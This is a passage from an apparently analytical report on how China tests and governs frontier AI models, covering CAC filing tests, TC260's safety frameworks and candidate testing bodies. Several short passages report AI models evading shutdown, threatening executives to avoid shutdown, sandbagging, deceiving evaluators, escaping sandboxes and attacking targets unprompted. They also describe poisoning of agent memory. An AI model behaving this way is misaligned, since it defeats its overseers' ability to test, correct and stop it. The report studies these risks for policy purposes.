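| Does it answer legitimate questions? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test penalizes refusals, because a model could pass the second by refusing everything. Its topics include China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a user mentioned Chinese history would fail. The censors want models that give acceptable answers to sensitive questions, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

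Under the 2024 document, developers must also check their training data, and they may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its material is illegal or harmful.

The main question bank has to cover all 31 risks. Eight concern content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, terrorist propaganda and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover violations of people's rights, inaccurate or unreliable answers, and commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets. The questions that a model must refuse come only from the first 17 risks.

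Some of this would be useful in any country. But none of the 31 headings directly covers whether a model can plan a cyberattack, help make a pathogen, deceive its testers or resist being shut down, so a model could get a perfect score and still cross all the Beijing red lines.

Adding questions about weapons to the existing bank wouldn't solve the problem, because the pass marks are too low. A model can pass even if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. That may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but it is far too lenient for instructions on making a pathogen. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, but a determined attacker learns from each refusal and changes the wording.

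The tests also measure a model's willingness to answer, not its ability. That is often good enough for a closed service, since users can reach the model only through the company's safeguards. But willingness is a poor guide to an open-weight model such as Lantern, which stopped refusing after a day of retraining.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 addresses these dangers in another document, the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, and released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, published an edition titled *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The introduction in that edition describes the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers.

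Version 2.0 of the framework was released on 15 September 2025. The government wrote it with research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Because technical experts and policy advisers helped shape the framework, it is better evidence of what specialists around the government think than a few phrases in a leader's speech.

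TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's essay. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the changes in an interview that China Daily excerpted. The first version dealt with risks in the technology and its applications, and the second added wider effects such as those on employment and ethics. The third pays more attention to AI agents and to embodied AI, such as robots, because mistakes by either can do damage outside a chat window.

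Martin (2026) calls the framework "guidance, not law" in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Wen agreed that it isn't mandatory but called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A company would be unwise to ignore it, especially because TC260 also writes the standard that reviewers use for filings. Still, a company can't fail the framework the way it can fail to get a filing number.

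TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) grades a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Regulators and companies then match their precautions to the grade. A system that helps run a power station would presumably rank high because of where it is used, and a popular chatbot because of how many people use it.

This works less well for a frontier model before its release. The model may be highly capable, but it has no users outside the company and could be deployed almost anywhere. Assessors would have to guess at two of the three factors or give much more weight to the third. The Venice signatories avoided this problem by making a model's abilities the trigger for closer scrutiny.

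TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles. It says that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

TC260, the committee that writes China's tests, supports this with reported incidents. Some models disabled a shutdown script to continue working. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test results and entered real systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety evaluations harder to trust.

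In the preface, TC260 notes that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, with models that learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. The preface treats self-improvement only as a trend to watch, which is some way short of the Beijing red line on the subject.

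The framework has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 groups these risks by whether they arise from an agent's use of identities and permissions, its planning, its use of outside tools, or its memory. For example, someone could poison an agent's memory or hijack one of its tools. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might form the intention to attack a computer network and do so on its own. Asking a chatbot 300 questions would not reveal much about these risks.

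TC260 calls promoting AI innovation its first priority and wants regulators to use "sandboxes", which let companies try new products under supervision and correct their mistakes. These are different from the closed computer environment that OpenAI's models escaped from. Its framework describes the regulator's role as 随行伴跑, "running alongside" the technology.

Ongoing supervision has advantages over a single test before release. An official who follows a product for months may notice risks that appear only when users give it new tools. But this approach relies on being able to correct mistakes, and TC260 notes that developers can't update every copy of an open-weight model. It also notes that the safeguards of closed models are hard for outsiders to audit.

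The framework's principles for catastrophic risks include research into guidelines that people can agree on. This is a sensible first step, but it suggests that TC260 does not think it has such guidelines yet.

### The June 2026 meeting and the missing AI law

Premier Li Qiang and the State Council came closest to the language of accreditation at an executive meeting on 29 June 2026, when they called for better "systems and rules for science and technology ethics, testing, and certification". The consultancy Trivium China, which quotes this translation in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), took the call to mean that "Beijing is getting ready to gate model releases."

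That interpretation may prove right, but it goes further than the text. Certification in China can be compulsory or voluntary, and the quoted phrases don't mention frontier models or any duty to obtain a certificate before release. The State Council might have meant robots, medical software or AI products in general.

Later events also support this view, though not conclusively. Xinhua reported that the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in July supported grading AI systems by type and risk, and faster work on safety standards. Version 3.0 of the framework came out in September, and Chen called for stronger reviews the same month. But no certification scheme for frontier models appears to have followed by early December.

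The call came from the State Council, which has the power to create new licences. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, creating one takes a law, a State Council regulation or, in some cases, a State Council decision. A ministry can't do it through its own rules, which helps explain why CAC runs a "filing" that works so much like a licence. The 2023 rules on generative AI leave room for a real licence, since providers must obtain one if a law or State Council regulation requires it. The State Council could therefore make accreditation compulsory without waiting for the legislature.

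China still has no general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023, and a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an unofficial draft that August. That draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), translated by Concordia AI for DigiChina, would have set up a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI. Developers would have needed a permit for anything on the list and only a filing for the rest. Putting frontier models on the list would have come very close to compulsory accreditation by a new state body.

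Other scholars' drafts followed. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, the editors say that by 2024 most legal academics in the debate wanted faster legislation. But these academics still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. The contributors came from several universities and CAICT, so the disagreement included people close to the ministries.

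The government has meanwhile moved in smaller steps. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, brings AI safety supervision into national law without setting up a licensing system. In November 2025, officials at a conference in Wuzhen, including vice-minister of justice Li Mingzheng, called for precise legal "red lines and high lines" for AI (China Daily, 2025). Ten months later, Chen was still asking for faster legislation.

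A patchwork of rules is easier to update, because agencies can revise their own rules more quickly than the legislature can amend a law. A law that defined a frontier model in 2023 would probably be outdated by now. The drawback is that each rule covers the problem it was written to address, which for generative AI was mostly content.

### Could the existing gate stop a dangerous model?

The main objection to relying on existing controls is that officials designed them for the wrong kind of danger. The duty to file depends on a service's influence on public opinion. More than half of the 31 risks concern forbidden or discriminatory content, and the refusal test covers only such content. CAICT, itself a state think tank, found in its January 2026 blue book on AI safety governance that traditional management was a poor fit for AI and that safety testing was becoming harder.

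Incentives may be as much of a problem as the tests. If officials approve a chatbot that insults the Party, users will post screenshots within hours and someone will be held responsible, whereas a model's hidden ability to carry out cyberattacks may go unnoticed for a year. Reviewers with limited time will therefore tend to look for political insults, because missing one could get them fired.

Defenders of the system can reply that its legal powers are much broader than its current tests. An inspector's right to demand technical help is not limited to political content. TC260 could add dangerous capabilities to the standard, with far stricter pass marks, and CAC could ask for the results in the filing. Zhang and colleagues based their proposal for capability tests on this possibility. The drafters could start from the framework, in which TC260 has already described many of the behaviours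 they would need to test for.

The case for relying on existing controls is convincing for public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already reviews each service against a written standard before launch and can hold it back. If that review included good tests for dangerous capabilities, it would in effect be accreditation, and China could have it sooner than a new institute. The CAC would need staff who can run such tests, but so would an institute.

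The case for relying on existing controls is much less convincing for models that aren't offered as a public service. The 2023 rules don't cover a model that a company uses only in-house. A company that publishes weights isn't clearly offering a service either, although it gives users more than a chatbot would. Most leading Chinese developers also run public chatbots, so CAC can put informal pressure on them. But this pressure depends on officials knowing about the model in time and being willing to use a company's chatbot licence as leverage over something else.

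Chen's proposed legislation could close part of this gap. He wants specific laws on AI research and development as well as on its use. A duty to report and test a model during development would apply before the company deployed it internally or published the weights, the stage at which the Oxford signatories wanted regulators to start.

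## The case for putting development first

People who put development first would not welcome a requirement to test models during development, whichever agency enforced it. They accept that AI needs rules, but they think China has more to lose by moving slowly than by occasionally releasing a risky model.

Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) describes the American debate as between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as between control and speed. Control here means the Party's command over information, data and social order. A chatbot that spreads political rumours is plainly a control problem in this sense, but a model that deceives its testers may not look like one until it does damage.

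Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed, but acknowledges that the two camps overlap. Neither camp wants slower development. Lee interprets Chen Yixin's essay to mean that security allows development to continue. The scientists who worry about losing control of AI appear to have much less authority than either camp.

### The danger of falling behind

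In 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and nearly put it out of business. Within weeks Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies, as the researcher Kristy Loke recounts in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026). Restrictions on advanced chips followed. This experience gave China good reason not to depend on foreign AI, and the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreign users in June 2026 gave it another. Lian Jye Su of Omdia told reporters that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International.

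China also has little room to slow down. Brookings estimates that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind the American ones, and Chinese start-ups are short of both chips and capital. The US government shows no sign of waiting for them to catch up. If the next few years decide which country leads in AI, a Chinese developer can't make up six months spent waiting for approval.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a short lead could become permanent dominance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), accepts that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain from joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. But he doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to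 accept. If he is right, a few months of testing might cause a Chinese company to lose customers without endangering the country.

Accreditation also would not have to delay most models. Under the Venice proposal, only models above an early-warning threshold would need the full procedure. A hospital's appointment assistant or a factory's inspection system could launch as it does now. The number of Chinese companies making large models is also falling. The exhibition at the World AI Conference had more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

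The delay would matter, however, to the few leading developers. The imaginary Lantern waited five months, about as long as the gap that British testers measured between Chinese and American models on cyber tasks. Giving the institute a deadline and starting the tests before training ends would help shorten the delay.

Loke points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all appeared after China introduced its 2023 rules on generative AI, so regulation hasn't stopped Chinese companies from catching up. This is useful evidence, but those rules mainly concern what a chatbot says, which a company can usually fix late in development. They rarely require a company to hold back a model's weights. Tests for dangerous capabilities could be more disruptive.

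An accident could also slow development. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people, the Chinese government cut train speeds and suspended approvals for new railway projects. A serious accident with a Chinese frontier model might well lead to a response that is harsher and more hurried than a testing scheme.

### Whether the state could pull the plug

Some people in China think that fears of losing control are exaggerated because the state could simply shut down a dangerous system. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report in *The Straits Times*, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible.

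After deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the Chinese state cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. State-owned companies run the country's main networks, and private cloud providers can't easily refuse a government order. Su thinks this central authority may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. On this view, the government should invest in its emergency powers and let developers get on with their work.

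Those powers work best against a system that runs on known machines in China and causes visible trouble. Chinese open-source models have more than 10 billion cumulative downloads, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Officials in Beijing can't switch off the copies on foreign computers. They also have to notice a problem in time, which is harder when a model hides its abilities from testers, as TC260 has described some models doing.

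The people who control the switch may come under pressure too. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Andrew Yao has cited a model that tried to avoid shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives.

A blackout will also become more harmful as AI spreads. In 2026 the government could suspend most chatbots without much harm. If hospitals, factories and banks come to depend on AI agents, shutting those agents down could itself cause an emergency. The government's success in promoting AI would therefore weaken the argument that it can always turn AI off.

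Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted by The News International, thinks neither the Chinese nor the American government is ready for a real loss of control. Not all official publications treat the danger as exaggerated. *Qiushi* warned about human survival in November, and according to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

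### The exchange of September 2026

The argument that safety warnings serve American companies became prominent in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's escaped models had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

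He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

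Amodei said pacing meant that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and that third parties would confirm they had done so. He said this would not involve halting training or technical progress. His position is fairly close to what the Chinese advocates of testing want.

The part about China was much less likely to appeal to them. Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Global Times quoted his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But he also said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

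On Sunday President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Global Times published an editorial against the essay the same day, and just after midnight it published a long article quoting three Chinese experts. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile".

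When a journalist asked about the essay on Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). His reply concerned how countries should treat each other and did not address whether AI could escape control.

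That same day, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warns about deceptive and self-improving models. Beijing had rejected an American plan for pacing AI but published some of the same concerns. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

State media continued the attack, with one Global Times commentary that circulated on WeChat treating the proposal as a Cold War script. On 16 September, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presented American supporters and opponents of a slowdown as sharing the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Trump and Xi met later that month, and neither side agreed to any slowdown.

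In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### Whom a slowdown would serve

Amodei's Chinese critics can make much of their case from his own words. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic has also said that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the company wants China to accept a race that the United States has already arranged to win.

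The commercial motive is also plausible. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that cheap Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that AI companies benefit when people believe AI will decide national security, because being seen as "strategic infrastructure" raises their political importance and valuations. Some Americans have similar suspicions. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and objected to letting the industry police itself.

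All this is a good reason to distrust a slowdown on Anthropic's terms, but it is little evidence either way on whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning. Yao, Zeng Yi and the other Chinese signatories at Oxford had given similar warnings three years earlier, and they had no reason to want to raise Anthropic's share price. Liu himself said that long-term risks should be taken seriously.

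The argument is even weaker against a Chinese institute that tests Chinese models to a Chinese standard. Beijing would decide which models to hold back and for how long, and it would not have to accept American chip controls. American companies could still gain if only Chinese developers faced delays. But Ma claims that no company will slow down by itself, and Zhang Hongjiang gives the same reason for wanting outside supervision.

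### Adoption targets and local spending

The government's main AI policy gives officials strong reasons to favour speed. In August 2025 the State Council launched the "AI+" initiative to bring AI into manufacturing, science, health care and other fields. Its targets are for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, another *New York Times* report, published in The Star, describes these targets more loosely as AI penetrating those shares of Chinese society.

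Officials can count devices and users, but they can't count the accidents that testing prevented. Even so, the targets concern how many people use AI, not how capable the best model is. China could probably meet many of them with models it already has, so strict tests for a few new frontier models need not delay progress toward them.

Local governments also favor development. They offer AI companies funding, cheap office space, some computing power and, often most valuable, access to city and provincial leaders. In a collection written with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin says the state assesses regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A dangerous model could eventually damage stability, but the official who attracted its developer may have been promoted by then.

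Some of this spending does not help China catch up. The Party secretary of Guangxi, which plays a minor role in AI, said the region could not be absent from the industry. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, warned that blind local support could create overcapacity. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Local enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that the country needs every new AI project as soon as possible.

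### Why companies treat safety as compliance

Graylin found in conversations at the conference in Shanghai that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety much more as a regulatory requirement than as a research priority of their own. Like CAC's reviewers, companies have more to fear from a politically offensive answer than from a hidden danger. Lee notes that long-term risks are hard to prioritise when a company's political and commercial survival is already at stake.

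Companies may also expect others to do the difficult work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American research into alignment, which means making a model reliably pursue the aims its developers intended. This strategy could save a lot of money, but it assumes that American companies will solve the problem and publish the solution. It also works less well the closer China gets to the frontier, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that American talk of safety is mostly marketing.

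Several people at Chinese laboratories complained to Graylin that American limits on computing power make safety worse. They said that having fewer chips leaves them less computing power for testing and makes them more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and engineers spend extra time adapting models to them.

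Chips are scarce, and careful testing of agents can take many long runs. But the laboratories choose how to divide the chips they have, and might use extra ones to train a bigger model. Even a poor laboratory could set aside the share for safety that the Oxford signatories wanted. Testing mostly involves running a finished model, which needs much less computing power than training it. Paul Triolo, who contributed to the same collection, expects leading developers to move that kind of work to domestic chips before they move their main training runs. A state institute with its own chips could supply some of the computing power for testing.

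The companies' incentives may be changing. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. Recent decisions by DeepSeek, MiniMax and others to restrict some releases support her view. Still, a company that adopts a policy under pressure can drop it when the pressure eases.

### What the Chinese public thinks

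Supporters of rapid development can point to public opinion. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. The Star suggests this is because most leading Chinese models are free, people use AI in everyday apps, and many have seen technology improve their lives within a generation. Censorship may also contribute, since censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes.

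People can be optimistic about AI and still support strict checks. Some Chinese parents told interviewers that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones. An accident that exposed weak testing could damage that confidence. An older survey published by the Jamestown Foundation found opinion more divided on a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, with 43 per cent of respondents opposed and 35 per cent in favour. The question came from an open letter of March 2023, so the answers are a poor guide to opinion after the incidents of 2026.

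Worry about jobs is growing, although the evidence comes more from experts and officials than from polls of the public. Sheehan's informal poll of policy advisers showed this worry rising sharply. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has warned that the gains from new technology do not trickle down to employment. In January 2026 state media said the government would soon publish a plan to address AI's effect on jobs.

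Worry about job losses could slow the spread of AI more than fear of rogue AI does, because local leaders are responsible for employment and stability. But it would do little to strengthen the case for the proposed institute, since a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still put people out of work.

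## Which Chinese body could test frontier models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it doesn't test models. To accredit frontier models, China would have to turn CnAISDA into a testing body or give the job to another one. Either body would need the skill to examine a model, the authority to require the developer to submit it, and enough independence to fail it.

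### How CnAISDA became a network

The idea of a Chinese institute came up in public in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Singer and colleagues recount that several Chinese panellists warmed to it after hearing the physicist Max Tegmark. Rival groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute (AISI). Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide about a research network with a slightly different name. He also became director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).

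The government backed a coalition. On 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads, presented CnAISDA to the world. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
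- three research laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry (MIIT): CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

The new Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes were not on the list, although Zeng himself appears among CnAISDA's experts. CCID is the most surprising member because it has done little on AI and mostly supports industry bodies such as the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative help, or to argue for development in a group where many people worry about safety.

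They think the government chose a network because it didn't want to "pick winners". Choosing a single institute would have favoured one city, ministry or university over others with a similar claim. Canada, France and India also divided the work among existing organisations. A network costs little, and the government can still choose a single institution later. But a network would be poorly suited to judging models, since its eight institutions would have to agree on whether a model had passed, and at least two of them, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, develop models themselves.

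The association's name also leaves its purpose open. The English version puts safety before development, while the Chinese version puts development first.

### What CnAISDA does

According to the document CnAISDA presented in Paris, foreign institutes work on evaluation, research and standards. Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA would do any of this in China. Four months after the launch, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in meetings with foreign institutes, and its experts also advised the government.

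CnAISDA's official standing was also vague. Fu Ying said the government supported it, and an NDRC official later confirmed this. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC might be the sponsor. If they are right, the sponsor plans China's economic growth but doesn't regulate AI models.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written by the same authors for AI Frontiers after the World AI Conference of July 2025, calls CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". CnAISDA hosted well-attended panels at the conference, where foreign and Chinese experts discussed technical verification and the risks of AI agents. Chinese companies also renewed their 2024 safety commitments under its name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second, and CnAISDA had no way to make it sign.

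A year later the association's programme was more technical. On the evening of 18 July 2026, during that year's conference, it held a closed-door meeting on evaluating frontier models, setting safety standards and getting countries to recognise each other's standards. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. The three risks he named were misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people who rely on AI get worse at thinking. A laboratory could test a model for the first two, but could hardly detect the third by examining the model alone.

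Xue Lan spoke about assessing national AI capability, and Yao's colleague Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" for AI. Maturity models come from software engineering, where they usually grade how well an organisation works rather than the quality of any one product. Such a scheme might help an institute decide which developers' own test results to trust, or which outside laboratories to approve.

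The participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have, so that question was apparently still open 17 months after Paris. CnAISDA had the same eight members and still described itself as a platform for dialogue and cooperation. It promised more research on evaluation and more work on standards. Its members have clearly moved closer to practical testing, but nothing suggests that the association can require a developer to hand over a model or hold back its release.

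### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Two days before that meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had announced China's support for such a body a year earlier. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system and as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. More countries joined later, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, whose representatives signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

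China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to do so and that the organisation had 38 founding members, Yicai reported. China was still working to get the organisation running.

WAICO is unlikely to become a testing body. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives, but Xinhua reported in July that its three priorities are helping developing countries build up their AI, promoting industrial cooperation (including on open-source software), and supporting the UN. Xinhua added that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. A government that joined on those terms would have good reason to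 object if WAICO tried to stop a model's release.

The new organisation, WAICO, changes CnAISDA's position. In early 2025 CnAISDA was unusual as a Chinese channel for talks on frontier AI outside the UN. WAICO now has a treaty, a headquarters and member states, and will probably take over much of the job of representing China to other governments, especially poorer ones. That leaves CnAISDA with the narrower job of talking to foreign testers. None of WAICO's founders named by Caixin Global was among the ten initial members of the international network of AI safety institutes, so the two Chinese bodies have largely different audiences.

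This might push CnAISDA towards technical work, because foreign testers will want to compare methods and results. The agenda of the July meeting is consistent with that. Officials may instead lose interest in CnAISDA now that they have a grander organisation to promote.

### The candidates

Some of CnAISDA's members already test models, so one of them could do the job that the association can't. CAICT has the closest relations with companies because it works through the industry alliance it leads. CAICT asked the 17 companies that had signed the alliance's safety commitments to report by mid-March 2025 how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* took this as a sign that CAICT was serious, but noted that the companies didn't have to comply.

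CAICT also has competition within its own ministry. In July 2026 another MIIT body, a national centre for industrial information security, invited others to help it build a safety benchmark for large models. Securities Times listed content safety, value alignment and robustness among the topics. If MIIT has not settled on one tester, it will be even harder for the whole government to agree on one.

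The Shanghai AI Laboratory has probably done the most relevant work on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models alongside the risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI. It ran the tests with Inspect, evaluation software from the British institute, so foreigners should find the work easier to check. But IAPS describes the laboratory's main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its stated focus.

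The local safety institutes are harder to assess. Singer and colleagues write that Beijing-AISI works like an AI safety institute for the municipality and appears to evaluate Chinese models. Its launch date is uncertain, since DigiChina gives September 2024 and the Asia Society gives February 2025. A city institute would be limited as a national examiner because neither Beijing nor Shanghai has any authority in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters. An institute that failed a local company's model would also upset the city government that hosts it.

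TC260 is a standards committee and has no obvious need for a testing laboratory, but it would be a natural choice to write the standard that models must meet. Its draft list of January 2025 already included standards for testing benchmarks and a guide to building safeguards. TC260 brought in research institutes and companies for version 3.0 of its safety framework. Committees that write technical standards normally do this because companies know the technology, but the companies' involvement is a good reason to have another body decide whether their models pass.

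The last option is a new agency, which would start with no laboratory or reputation but also no opponents. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the candidates' staff and computing power, so the table's column for those figures is the least certain.

| Candidate | Staff and computing power | Legal authority | Access to unreleased models | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
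| CAICT | Experienced evaluators; computing power unclear | None of its own, though it could borrow MIIT's | What companies agree to share | Leads their industry alliance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Researchers and machines that can also train models | None | By agreement | Develops models itself |
| Beijing and Shanghai institutes | Probably small | None outside their cities | By agreement | Host cities court AI companies |
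| TC260 | Outside experts; no known testing centre | Writes standards that regulators use | None | Companies help to draft its documents |
| A new agency | Would have to recruit people and buy machines | Whatever a law or the State Council grants | Could be compulsory | None, apart from its recruits' former jobs |

The new agency looks best in the table partly because it is still only a proposal. It would have to hire from the same small group of people as DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Such hiring has already caused trouble at its American counterpart, the US testing centre. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. But an agency that refuses to hire anyone from the developers will struggle to find people who know how frontier models work.

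### The expertise-authority gap

The table does not include CAC, which has the legal power that the Shanghai AI Laboratory lacks. However, CAC's reviews are not designed to find dangerous capabilities.

The Asia Society described this gap between expertise and authority. In its view, a government needs to combine technical evaluation, national-security review, diplomacy, an understanding of the effects on industry, and access to leaders who can authorise a decision. In both China and the United States, these are split among different agencies. In mid-2026 the Asia Society concluded that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

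If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a new Chinese model could break into a power grid's control systems, it could warn the developer, write to a ministry or publish its findings, but it couldn't stop the release. CAC could hold back a public chatbot built on the model, though its staff might not be able to repeat the test. The people best able to judge whether the attack would succeed on a real grid probably work for the security services or the grid operator. The developer might publish the model's weights before all these groups could meet.

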